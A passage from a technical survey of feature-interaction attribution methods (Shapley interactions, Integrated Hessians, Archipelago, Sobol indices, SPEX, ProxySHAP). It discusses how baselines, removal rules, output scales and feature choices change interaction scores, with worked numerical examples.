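The efficient versions are easy to read in practice. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction to the shapiq software package for these indices, uses a model of Californian house prices. For a house near San Francisco with a predicted price of $454,000, the Shapley values of longitude and latitude are both positive. When the decomposition includes pairs, latitude's own contribution nearly vanishes and an interaction with longitude takes its place. The model has apparently learned the city's location, which depends on both coordinates.

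### Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

Shapley-style methods switch features fully on or off. Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, moves along a path between the baseline b and the input x. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which scores a feature by averaging the output's slope in that feature along the straight line from b to x and multiplying by the feature's total change. The resulting score is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply the procedure to it a second time and ask how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i:

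Γ_ij = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

The second derivative is taken at b + αβ(x − b), where α and β both run from 0 to 1. Each term Γ_ii represents feature i's own effect, and all the terms add up to f(x) − f(b).

Following a path from a baseline to the input matters when the network's output is flat around that input. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on exclusive or, where the output is high if exactly one of two features is on. The network is flat at all four inputs, so its second derivatives are zero and a local method finds no interaction. Integrated Gradients gives both features zero when both are on, just as when both are off. When both are on, Integrated Hessians gives each feature a main effect of 5.48 and an interaction of −5.48 in each direction. These values sum to zero, which explains why the output returns to its baseline.

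Integrated Hessians requires second derivatives, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation after training. The scores then describe the smoothed network, although its outputs differ little from the original's. The method is fast because it usually needs to average over fewer than 300 points along the path. Sampling the Shapley interaction index for a network with 500 inputs, by contrast, would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 predictions. On simulated data with 20 known pair interactions, Integrated Hessians ranked the pairs about as well as the Shapley indices and better than the heuristic methods.

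It also showed why one sentiment classifier outperformed another. A pretrained transformer, which had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2 percent confidence. A simpler convolutional network, which had mostly negative interactions, classified the sentence as negative with 97.6 percent confidence.

Archipelago, by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, splits the job in two. ArchDetect decides which features interact, and ArchAttribute then scores each interacting group. For text and images, ArchDetect's strength for a pair is

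½ · (Δ(all other features)² + Δ(no other features)²)

This samples only two contexts, so the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially. The method merges overlapping pairs into separate groups, and ArchAttribute gives a group I the score

φ(I) = f(group at its actual values, everything else at baseline) − f(baseline)

That second quantity is a group's total effect, not its surplus. In the running example it is 2 for x2 and x3, but it would still be 1 for x1 and x2, which do not interact. Tsang and colleagues chose the total deliberately. They consider a positive score for two negative words uninterpretable, and surplus-based methods can produce one. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", pairs such as "bad" and "awful" score positive because each further negative word adds less than the last. Janizek and colleagues reply, correctly,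 that the two methods measure different things. A reader who wants to know whether a model combines two features needs the surplus.

The evidence for Archipelago needs the same care. On three of four synthetic functions with 40 features, ArchDetect ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while the Shapley interaction index did no better than chance. However, Tsang and colleagues had designed the functions to suit the two contexts that ArchDetect uses. ArchAttribute's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.836 with human sentiment labels, against 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor. People labelled the sentiment of each phrase as a whole, so the test favours methods that score a phrase's total effect rather than only the interaction between its words. It also measures agreement with human readers, whose judgments may differ from what the model computes.

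### When a method mixes separate and joint effects

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, use a two-feature function to check whether methods keep the two kinds of effect apart:

f(x) = x1 + x1·x2²

With a baseline of zero, x1 has an effect on its own, x2 has none, and the term x1·x2² is their joint effect. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the output is 10, of which 1 comes from x1 alone and 9 from the joint effect.

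| Method | x1 alone | x2 alone | x1 and x2 jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients, Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Serial Shapley value | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The serial Shapley value applies the Shapley value to its own output, as Integrated Hessians does with Integrated Gradients. Both methods get the total right but assign half or more of the joint effect to the inputs' separate effects. Someone reading the last row would conclude that x2 contributes 4 on its own, although changing x2 while x1 is zero does not change the output.

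The leak occurs because a serial method varies both features at once. To measure how x2 affects the score of x1, it scales x2 and x1 together, so part of their product looks like a response to a single feature. In the running example, Integrated Hessians likewise assigns only half of the joint effect of 2 to the pair x2 and x3. The Shapley interaction index gives the pair the full 9 but counts it twice, because its single-feature scores are Shapley values of 5.5 and 4.5, which already include that 9. The scores therefore add up to 19.

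Baniecki and colleagues propose a fix that works with any attribution method. They hold feature i at its actual value, compute its attribution with different sets of the other features present, and use the Shapley value to divide up the changes. The attribution i receives when it is alone is its separate effect. With Integrated Gradients as the attribution method, the example splits into 1 for x1, 0 for x2, 3 for the influence of x2 on the score of x1, and 6 for the reverse. The two directions add up to the correct total of 9, but the split between them depends on the attribution method. If Shapley values replace Integrated Gradients, each direction gets 4.5.

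A leak of this kind matters less for detecting interactions than for measuring them. Integrated Hessians still gives a nonzero score to the right pair and would give zero to a pair that never combines, but the sizes of its scores cannot be read as coefficients.

### Sobol indices, the global counterpart

The methods so far explain one prediction at a time. Engineers who study simulation models have long wanted to know which inputs account for the variation of the output over the whole range of inputs, and their standard tools are the Sobol indices. If the inputs are independent, the terms of the functional ANOVA are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. A term's Sobol index is its share of that variance.

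- The first-order index of feature i is S_i = Var(E[f | X_i]) / Var(f), its share on its own.
- The second-order index of a pair is S_ij = Var(E[f | X_i, X_j]) / Var(f) − S_i − S_j, the share that belongs only to the two together.
- The total index of feature i is 1 − Var(E[f | all features except X_i]) / Var(f), the share of every term that involves i.

If the three features of the running example are fair coins, the output has variance 1. The first-order indices are 0.25 each, and the second-order index of x2 and x3 is also 0.25. The total index is 0.25 for x1 and 0.5 for x2 and x3. A gap between a feature's total and first-order indices shows that the feature interacts with at least one other feature, but doesn't identify which.

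The classical estimator, called pick-freeze, resamples inputs in pairs. To estimate S_2, it draws a random input and then a second one that keeps the same x2 and redraws everything else. It runs the model on both and repeats this N times. Because the paired inputs share only x2, the covariance of their outputs estimates the variance due to x2. For the total index, it redraws x2 and keeps the rest. Half of the mean squared difference between the outputs then estimates the variance that involves x2 in any way.

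*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method gets all first-order and total indices from N(d + 2) runs by sharing samples. For images of 784 pixels and N = 1,000, that is 786,000 runs. Freezing each of the 306,936 pairs of pixels in turn would add about 300 million more.

Some newer estimators use existing samples instead of designed inputs. Portone and colleagues sort the samples into bins by the value of one feature and compare the output's variance inside the bins with its overall variance, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of features. They built the method for neural networks with 10,000 to 100,000 inputs, but restrict it to first-order indices because total indices need far more samples. *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (Chatterjee,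 Niu and Bhattacharya, 2026) compares each sample with its nearest neighbours instead of binning, and extends the approach to second-order indices.

Small Sobol indices are hard to estimate. Portone and colleagues tested a model with 1,000 inputs, of which 990 had true indices of around 0.0001. With 1,000 samples, noise inflated the estimates until their sum far exceeded 1, the theoretical maximum. Their remedy is a threshold below which an estimate counts as indistinguishable from zero. The problem is worse for pairs, because a second-order index is calculated by subtracting two estimates from a third, and 1,000 inputs form almost half a million pairs. A ranking of interactions by estimated Sobol index can therefore have pure noise near the top.

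### SPEX and the sparse Fourier transform

A 300-word film review has more possible word combinations than anyone could run through a model. Methods that list every set of features up to a given size become impractical at around 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions are large.

SPEX replaces words, sentences or image patches with a mask and records a score, for instance how strongly a classifier leans towards "positive" or how likely a language model finds its original answer. It then writes the score as a sum of parity terms:

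f(m) = Σ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ · F(k), summed over all sets of features k

Here m marks which features are present, and ⟨m,k⟩ counts how many of them belong to k. Whether that count is even or odd affects each term's sign but not its size. The Fourier coefficients F(k) amount to a functional ANOVA in which each feature is independently present with probability 1/2. The running example therefore has a constant of 1 and four coefficients of size 0.5, for x1, x2, x3 and the pair x2 and x3. The squares of those four coefficients are each 0.25, matching the Sobol indices above.

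SPEX searches for the large coefficients using ideas from telecommunications. It uses families of 256 masks, each family generated from a small random matrix. Within a family, many parity terms become indistinguishable, so the coefficients fall into 256 groups and the outputs determine only each group's sum. If large coefficients are rare, most groups contain at most one large coefficient.

To learn which set that coefficient belongs to, SPEX takes a chosen handful of features and reverses their masking throughout the family. The group's sum changes sign if the unknown set contains an odd number of those features and stays the same otherwise. Every reversal thus answers one yes-or-no question about the set. An error-correcting code, of the kind that protects messages on noisy channels, supplies the questions, and about 5·log2(d) of them identify a set of up to five features even when some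 answers are wrong. SPEX then subtracts what it has found, which exposes coefficients that shared a group, and repeats the search. With three independent families, the total is roughly

3 · 256 · 5 · log2(d)

or about 38,000 model runs for 1,000 features. There are more than eight trillion sets of five among 1,000 features.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on questions that require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and on questions about numbers in a paragraph (DROP). They used a small classifier (DistilBERT) and a Llama model with three billion parameters. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX did up to about 20 percent better than methods that score features one at a time. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found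 was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a commercial model that gave the wrong answer 92.1 percent of the time to a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. They could not have used a weight-based method, because OpenAI has not released the model's weights.

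### ProxySPEX and its successor

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number with a second assumption, that a strong interaction usually contains smaller strong ones. If three words interact strongly, for example, pairs of them usually do too. On 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80 percent of the subsets formed by removing one element from the strongest interactions were also among the strongest. SPEX had already achieved a close fit on these inputs, so the figure may be lower for inputs where it fits poorly.

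Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are good at finding such nested patterns from little data. ProxySPEX masks features at random, runs the model, and trains boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

| Task | Features | Number of features | Model |
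|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–128 | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
| DROP | words | 256–512 | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
| Image captions | patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

Butler and colleagues gave each method between 2 and 8 times d·log2(d) runs, or 4,096 to 16,384 runs for 256 words. As a comparison without interactions, they used LASSO, a linear regression that keeps only the most useful single features. ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs 15 to 25 percent better than LASSO on average, and it matched the fit of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets, so with fewer runs a user was better off ignoring interactions than estimating them with SPEX.

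Both methods depend on interactions being sparse, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when they aren't. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports this assumption. In the language models it examined, only a small fraction of interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero. A close fit to masked outputs is weaker support because it may not prove that the explanation is faithful.

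ProxySPEX also has a built-in bias, because it reports the interactions of the trees and not of the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with ProxySHAP. By linearity, any Shapley interaction of the model is the sum of two parts:

score of the model = score of the trees + score of (model − trees)

Thies and colleagues found a fast way to calculate the first part exactly. They estimate the second from the same model runs used to train the trees. Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression-based method, often by orders of magnitude. It also scales beyond 1,000 features.

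However, the correction can do more harm than good. The bound on its variance grows as d^(k−1) divided by the number of runs, where d is the number of features and k is the order of the interaction. With 100 features, pairs therefore need well over 100 runs, and triples need well over 10,000. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. When they explained how CLIP matches images to captions, using 60 to 72 features, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

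Many of the tabular models in the benchmark were boosted trees, which favours a method that imitates models with trees, but ProxySHAP also led on transformers and graph networks. For most small problems, Thies and colleagues computed the correct scores by running the model on every combination of up to 25 features. These scores use the same removal rule as the estimates, so an interaction that the masking creates would count as correct.

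## The case that an interaction depends on the question asked

For f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), the second difference is 1 with a baseline of (0, 0) but 0 with a baseline of (1, 0), because x1 has the same value in that baseline as in the input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same function to show that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong, and conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

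On this third view, "the interaction between x1 and x2" is undefined until someone specifies what replaces absent features, which output the score describes, and what counts as a feature. An interaction read from the weights and one estimated from perturbed inputs may then differ and both be right, because they are answers to different questions. Gevaert and Saeys make part of this precise by showing that three choices fully determine any removal-based score: which behaviour of the model it explains (such as one prediction or the loss over a dataset), how it removes features, and how it combines the results.

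### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on the application. The marginal rule is true to the model because it credits only the features the model uses, while the conditional rule shares credit among correlated features that carry the same information, which makes it true to the data.

Chen and colleagues use a bank as their example for the marginal rule. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation has to describe the bank's own model. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value under each rule, then set the top features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default far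 more than following the other ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model with coefficients β, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is exactly how far the log odds fall when x_i moves to its average μ_i.

Chen and colleagues' example for the conditional rule comes from biology, where researchers care about the genes, not one fitted model. They took real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they also give credit to genes that the model dropped.

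A further experiment weakens this case for the conditional rule. Marginal scores did about as well as conditional ones when the model was an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So a researcher who cares about the data can switch to a model like this and still use scores that are true to the model.

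All of these are single-feature scores for linear models, so they don't test what each rule does to pairs.

### Setting an input or observing it

Janzing and colleagues had argued a year earlier that the marginal rule is right in general, and for a causal reason. They separate the features of an object in the world from the inputs that a program receives. An applicant's income has causes and effects of its own. The number in the income field is something an analyst can overwrite, and doing so leaves the other fields alone. In Judea Pearl's notation for interventions, the average output after overwriting the fields in S is

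E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where Y is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal rule. The conditional rule gives the output to expect after observing x_S, when the other features shift along with it. The argument requires no knowledge of how income, age and debt affect each other, because its only causal claim is that the inputs cause the output.

In an example from Janzing and colleagues, f(x1, x2) = x1, where x2 always equals x1 and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), the pair has a Möbius coefficient of −0.5 under the conditional rule and zero under the marginal rule. The −0.5 correctly describes the data, in which x2 adds no information once x1 is known, but it misdescribes f, which ignores x2. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls this kind of interaction redundant and distinguishes it from synergistic interaction.

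The standard reply is that marginal draws can produce impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, a person whose marital status is "never married" and whose relationship is "husband". *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to answer "dog" when many pixels are black. If the removal rule blacks out pixels, the explanation of a real dog photo may largely reflect this tendency.

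Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often explanations fail on synthetic data with 20 features. In 99 percent of the data points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features received the five largest scores. Marginal explanations failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest, while conditional explanations failed much less often. Marginal explanations failed because splicing features from a "0" point and a "1" point creates a new outlier, so the forest classified the spliced point as an outlier before the five unusual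 features were added.

In these cases, the explanations fail to show what makes a point unusual in the data. But the forest does give spliced inputs high outlier scores, and a marginal explanation correctly averages over that behaviour. The objection is still serious, because an average over inputs that never occur may explain little about the predictions people care about.

A second experiment by Frye and colleagues separates the two questions more clearly. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original on 98.5 percent of the data, but its marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores for the two models were similar. The zero is the right answer to whether the new model responds to the sex field, but not to whether its predictions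 still differ in ways that track sex, because other fields can carry the same information.

Attributions that are true to the data can also mislead about causes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose rises with diabetes and with the carbohydrates in the breakfast, and in their example carbohydrates have no connection with diabetes. Conditional Shapley values nevertheless make a large breakfast appear to lower the risk of diabetes, because it is another possible explanation for a high glucose reading. This inference is sound for prediction, and it is a joint effect, since carbohydrates are informative only together with glucose, but it would be absurd as medical advice. Martin and Haufe correct it by intervening on the other features, which requires a causal diagram that the data alone generally cannot supply.

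Fumagalli and colleagues leave the removal rule to the user. They define a functional ANOVA for each of three rules (baseline, marginal and conditional) and order them by how much the data distribution affects the result. In their guide, the user decides how far an explanation should reflect that distribution, along with other questions such as whether to explain one prediction or the whole model. They also prove that the marginal and conditional rules agree when features are independent, and that a baseline at the feature means gives the same result if the function is also linear in each feature when the others stay fixed.

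Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the choice. Their ten-item checklist includes the removal rule, the output and the definition of a feature. Still, for tree models on tabular data, they recommend using the marginal rule by default and discussing the conditional rule where the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another.

### Logits, probabilities and decisions

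Classifiers usually compute a logit, an unbounded score, and then convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit is −4 at the baseline, each of two features adds 2, and the system answers "yes" when the probability is at least 0.5.

| Features present | Logit | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 0.018 | 0 |
| first only | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| second only | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
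| both | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| **Second difference** | **0** | **0.280** | **1** |

The logit has no interaction, the probability has an interaction of about 0.28, and the decision is a logical AND. Every column uses the same removal rule, features and network.

The interaction on the probability scale comes from the curve that converts logits to probabilities. The curve is nearly flat at −4 and steepest at 0, so adding the second feature moves the probability further than adding the first. Starting from a logit of −2, the same two features have no interaction on the probability scale. Starting from 0, their interaction is −0.28, because the curve flattens again as the probability approaches 1. A researcher who records probabilities could therefore find that two features reinforce each other on one input and substitute for each other on another, even though the model only adds their effects on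 the logit.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds the same dependence in single-feature scores. If a model is additive in log odds, a feature's Shapley value for the log odds depends only on that feature's own value, but its Shapley value for the probability also depends on the other features. The problem also arises in psychology experiments. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan call an interaction removable if it appears or disappears with the choice of scale, and they list yes-or-no outcomes among the situations where this matters.

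Some interactions remain under every increasing transformation of the output. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 0 with both. Each feature raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present, so no increasing transformation can make their effects additive. A claim that a feature's effect reverses in this way is therefore safer than a claim that two features strengthen each other.

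Frye and colleagues explain probabilities, while *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) explains logits. A bilinear layer's interaction matrix can describe a logit but not the probability, which is not a quadratic function of the input. Someone who perturbs inputs and records probabilities will find interactions that are missing from the matrix, and both results can be correct.

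With more than two classes, an interaction in one class's logit may have no effect on the model's predictions. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding x1·x2 to every class's logit would give each logit a new interaction without changing any prediction. Measuring interactions on the difference between two logits avoids this problem, because any term shared by all classes cancels.

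### What counts as a feature

As the eigendecomposition of the running example showed, a product of two features is also a difference of two squares:

x1·x2 = [(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²] / 4

The product x1x2 equals (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4. It is a pure interaction between x1 and x2, but it is also a function of their sum plus a function of their difference, so the sum and the difference do not interact. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 3, and all of it is interaction when the features are x1 and x2. If the features are instead the sum and the difference, which are 4 and 2, their separate effects are 4 and −1 and their interaction is zero. Apart from scaling, these new features are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees.

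The rotation also changes which inputs the model is run on. Removing the sum while keeping the difference means running it on (1, −1), an input that removing x1 or x2 never produces.

For any one purely quadratic output, rotating to the eigenvectors of its interaction matrix Q removes every interaction. Rotation preserves the sum of the squared entries of Q but changes how that sum is divided between single-feature effects and interactions. However, the rotation that removes one output's interactions usually leaves interactions in another. Two interaction matrices become diagonal under the same rotation only if multiplying them in either order gives the same result.

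Convention guides the choice of features in images, tables and text, but doesn't fully settle it. In f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3, treating x2 and x3 as one group turns their interaction into that group's own effect. Merging pixels into patches does the same to interactions between pixels within a patch. If one language model splits a word into two tokens and another keeps it whole, the word's meaning may appear as an interaction in the first model and as a single effect in the second. Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that scores over pixels, patches, tokens and words are not directly comparable unless the researcher says how one set of units maps onto the other.

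Convention gives little guidance on which features to use inside a network. The five dictionaries that Pearce and colleagues trained on one layer gave different descriptions of the same weights, so a statement such as "negation interacts with sentiment" describes the layer and the dictionary together. The table of interactions can't show that the dictionary's directions affect the model's computation, for example because later layers use them. That requires separate evidence.

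The choice of features can settle the dispute about removal rules. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the marginal and conditional rules agree. If x1 and x2 are jointly normal, correlated and have equal variance, their sum and difference are such factors. But x1·x2 has no interaction when it is written in terms of that sum and difference.

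### Whether every answer is then acceptable

One objection is that this view protects every method from criticism. If a score looks wrong, its defender can say that it answers a different question. A researcher could also try several baselines, scales and groupings and publish the combination that gives the most striking interaction.

The reply is that a fully stated question has one answer, which anyone with access to the model can check. If the question is what the second difference for x2 and x3 is in the running example, with a baseline of zero, the answer is 2. Integrated Hessians gives 1, which is wrong for this question, though it may measure something else. Sarpong and Commey apply the same idea to disagreements between methods. They would first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare removal rules and baselines, then measure the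 approximation error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is evidence about the methods or the model.

This reply establishes correctness but doesn't settle which question to ask, which depends on the explanation's purpose. Freiesleben classifies explanations by whether they are associative or causal and whether they concern the model or the phenomenon it models. Koenig derives separate target quantities for advising people on how to change a decision and for learning about the world. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) gives an example where a mismatch between question and purpose would be dangerous. Doctors who use an explanation of a mortality model to choose a medication are assuming that the drug will affect the patient, not just the model's output.

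For a bilinear layer, stating the question in full also makes it possible to compare the weights with the results of perturbing the inputs. If the question is about the layer's own output, with its original inputs as features and a fixed baseline b, then the second difference for features i and j must equal 2·Q_ij·(x_i − b_i)·(x_j − b_j), and any estimate of it that gives a different value is wrong.

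## When Sobol and Shapley estimates match the weights

A bilinear layer, like any other quadratic model, has an output of the form

f(x) = c + Σ a_i·x_i + Σ Q_ij·x_i·x_j, with the last sum over all i and j

To take the second difference for features i and j, hold the other features at any values and switch x_i and x_j between their actual values and the baseline b. Every term that lacks x_i or x_j cancels, which leaves

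2·Q_ij·(x_i·x_j − x_i·b_j − b_i·x_j + b_i·b_j) = 2·Q_ij·(x_i − b_i)·(x_j − b_j)

The other features have dropped out, so the second difference is the same in every context. The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over contexts, as do Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap with highest order 2, so all three give the pair exactly this score. For the running example f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (2, 3, −1), with a baseline of zero, the pair x2 and x3 gets 2·3·(−1) = −6, and the other two pairs get zero.

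The agreement covers pairs only, since the Shapley interaction index also counts half of each pair's score towards each of its two features.

Someone who can only query a quadratic model can also use this equality to reconstruct all its interactions, because dividing each pair score by (x_i − b_i)·(x_j − b_j) gives 2·Q_ij. For an image of 784 pixels this takes 307,721 runs, with one at the baseline, one for each pixel and one for each pair. With access to the weights, a few matrix multiplications give the same numbers.

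Ordinary Shapley values also take little computation when a model has only pairwise interactions. Suppose we switch the features on in some order, then start over in the reverse order. Feature i adds its own effect in both passes, plus its interactions with the earlier features in the first pass and with the rest in the second. The average is its own effect plus half of each of its interactions, which is its Shapley value. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) uses this method on a network restricted to pairwise interactions, where it needs only 2(d + 1) model runs per background sample for d features.

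*Shapley Values* (2025) proves a similar result for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression on sampled sets of present features. If the sample includes the complement of every set in it, 2(d − 1) well-chosen sets give the exact values for a model with d features and no interactions above pairs. This makes it possible to test for larger interactions without access to the weights. If different choices of sets give different Shapley values, the model has interactions among three or more features. The test depends on how many features interact, not on the degree of the term, so x1²·x2³ would pass.

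### Variance shares from squared coefficients

If the inputs are independent, the functional ANOVA term of a pair is the same expression with the means as the baseline, 2·Q_ij·(x_i − μ_i)·(x_j − μ_j). Its variance is

4·Q_ij²·Var(x_i)·Var(x_j)

and dividing by the variance of the whole output gives the pair's Sobol index. In the running example with means of zero and variances of one, x1 contributes 1 and the pair x2 and x3 contributes 4, so the Sobol indices are 0.2 and 0.8.

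The pair's index was 0.25 when the same three inputs were fair coins. If x2 and x3 instead have means of 3 and variances of 1, each contributes 36 to the variance on its own, and the pair's index falls to 4/77, or about 0.05, even though the weights are the same in all three cases.

Engineers have long used this link between coefficients and variance in polynomial chaos expansions, which approximate slow simulations with polynomials. Apart from the constant, the basis polynomials have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated under the chosen input distribution. The output's variance is then the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant's. A feature set's Sobol index is the part of that sum from terms with exactly those features.

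For standard normal inputs, the first basis polynomial is x itself, so the running example is already a polynomial chaos expansion. Its coefficients are 1 and 2, and their squares, divided by their sum, again give 0.2 and 0.8. A diagonal entry Q_ii multiplies x_i², which equals a constant plus √2 times the second basis polynomial, so it adds 2·Q_ii² to the variance that x_i contributes alone.

A quadratic in 784 pixels has 308,505 basis terms, and a cubic has about 81 million. *Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (Exenberger, Ranftl and Peharz, 2026) avoids listing every term by building the polynomial as a layered network of sums and products. Each product combines parts that depend on separate groups of inputs. If the inputs are independent, the mean of such a product is the product of its parts' means, so a pass through the network can calculate means, variances and Sobol indices exactly.

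On a benchmark function with 100 inputs and known Sobol indices, the network closely reproduced the first-order and total indices in less than a second. For a standard neural network trained on the same function, estimating the indices from 100 million samples took hours, and the first-order estimates were inaccurate.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimator, because the standard network may also have learned the function less well. Exenberger and colleagues made a more direct check by comparing their formulas for means and covariances with large-sample estimates. They also fitted two physics datasets, each with 4,096 correlated inputs, but could not derive Sobol indices directly from these fits because the method assumes independent inputs.

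### What the scores leave out

A Sobol index is computed from squares, so 2·x2·x3 and −2·x2·x3 both get 0.8. It also depends on how much the inputs vary. If x2 has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the pair's index drops from 0.8 to about 0.04. The pairs with the highest Sobol indices account for the most variation in a population, but they may not have the largest coefficients. The weakness of coefficients is that they depend on units. Recording x2 in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficients by 100 but leaves the Sobol indices unchanged.

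A local score has a sign, but it can differ from the coefficient's. The score of −6 above came from a coefficient of +2 because x3 was below its baseline. The score is also zero when either feature equals its baseline. With an all-black baseline, an image classifier's score is zero for every pair that includes a black pixel, however large the pair's entry in Q. To detect that entry, researchers need inputs in which neither pixel is black, or a different baseline.

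For the product x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians assigns half of a purely joint effect to the self-terms, which pair each feature with itself. The mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so each of the two cross-terms is the average of αβ over the unit square, which is 1/4. Janizek and colleagues also include an average slope in their definition of a self-term. The slope in each feature equals the other feature's value, which is αβ along the path, so each self-term is also 1/4.

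For a quadratic model, each cross-term is a quarter of the pair's full score, whatever the baseline, so multiplying it by four gives the full score. The factor changes with the degree of the polynomial. For x1·x2² in the example from Baniecki and colleagues, each cross-term accounted for 2 of the 9 units of joint effect.

### Two functions with correlated inputs

Of the removal rules, only a fixed baseline gives scores that don't involve the data distribution, so correlation cannot change those scores. To examine the other rules, we can compare the additive function x1 + x2 with the pure product x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation ρ.

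Under the conditional rule, knowing x1 changes the expected value of x2 to ρ·x1. In the additive function, the rule therefore assigns (1 + ρ)·x1 to x1 alone and (1 + ρ)·x2 to x2 alone. Their sum overshoots the output, so the rule assigns the difference, −ρ·(x1 + x2), to the pair. With ρ = 0.9, the output of 2 at (1, 1) splits into 1.9 for x1, 1.9 for x2 and a false interaction of −1.8.

To summarise such effects over a dataset, Fumagalli and colleagues define what they call a sensitivity game. The value of a feature set is the variance of the output that the removal rule gives when only that set is present. For the additive function under the conditional rule, each feature has the value (1 + ρ)² and the two together have 2 + 2ρ. The pair's Möbius coefficient is

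2 + 2ρ − 2·(1 + ρ)² = −2ρ·(1 + ρ)

which is a share of −ρ of the output's variance.

For the product, the expected output given x1 is ρ·x1², which has variance 2ρ², and the same holds for x2. The full output has variance 1 + ρ², so the pair's coefficient is

1 + ρ² − 4ρ² = 1 − 3ρ²

When the correlation ρ is about 0.58, a function that consists entirely of an interaction has a pair coefficient of zero.

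Marginal removal gives the additive function the correct local pair term of zero. For the product, it gives x1·x2 + ρ. The extra ρ appears because, when both features are absent, marginal removal draws them jointly from the data, where their product averages ρ. At (0.5, −0.5) with ρ = 0.9, the pair term is therefore +0.65, whereas a baseline of zero gives −0.25. Drawing the absent features independently of each other would remove the extra ρ.

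The marginal variance shares have a different problem. In the additive function, each feature has variance 1 but their sum has variance 2 + 2ρ, so these shares attribute the remaining 2ρ to the pair, even though the function has no interaction.

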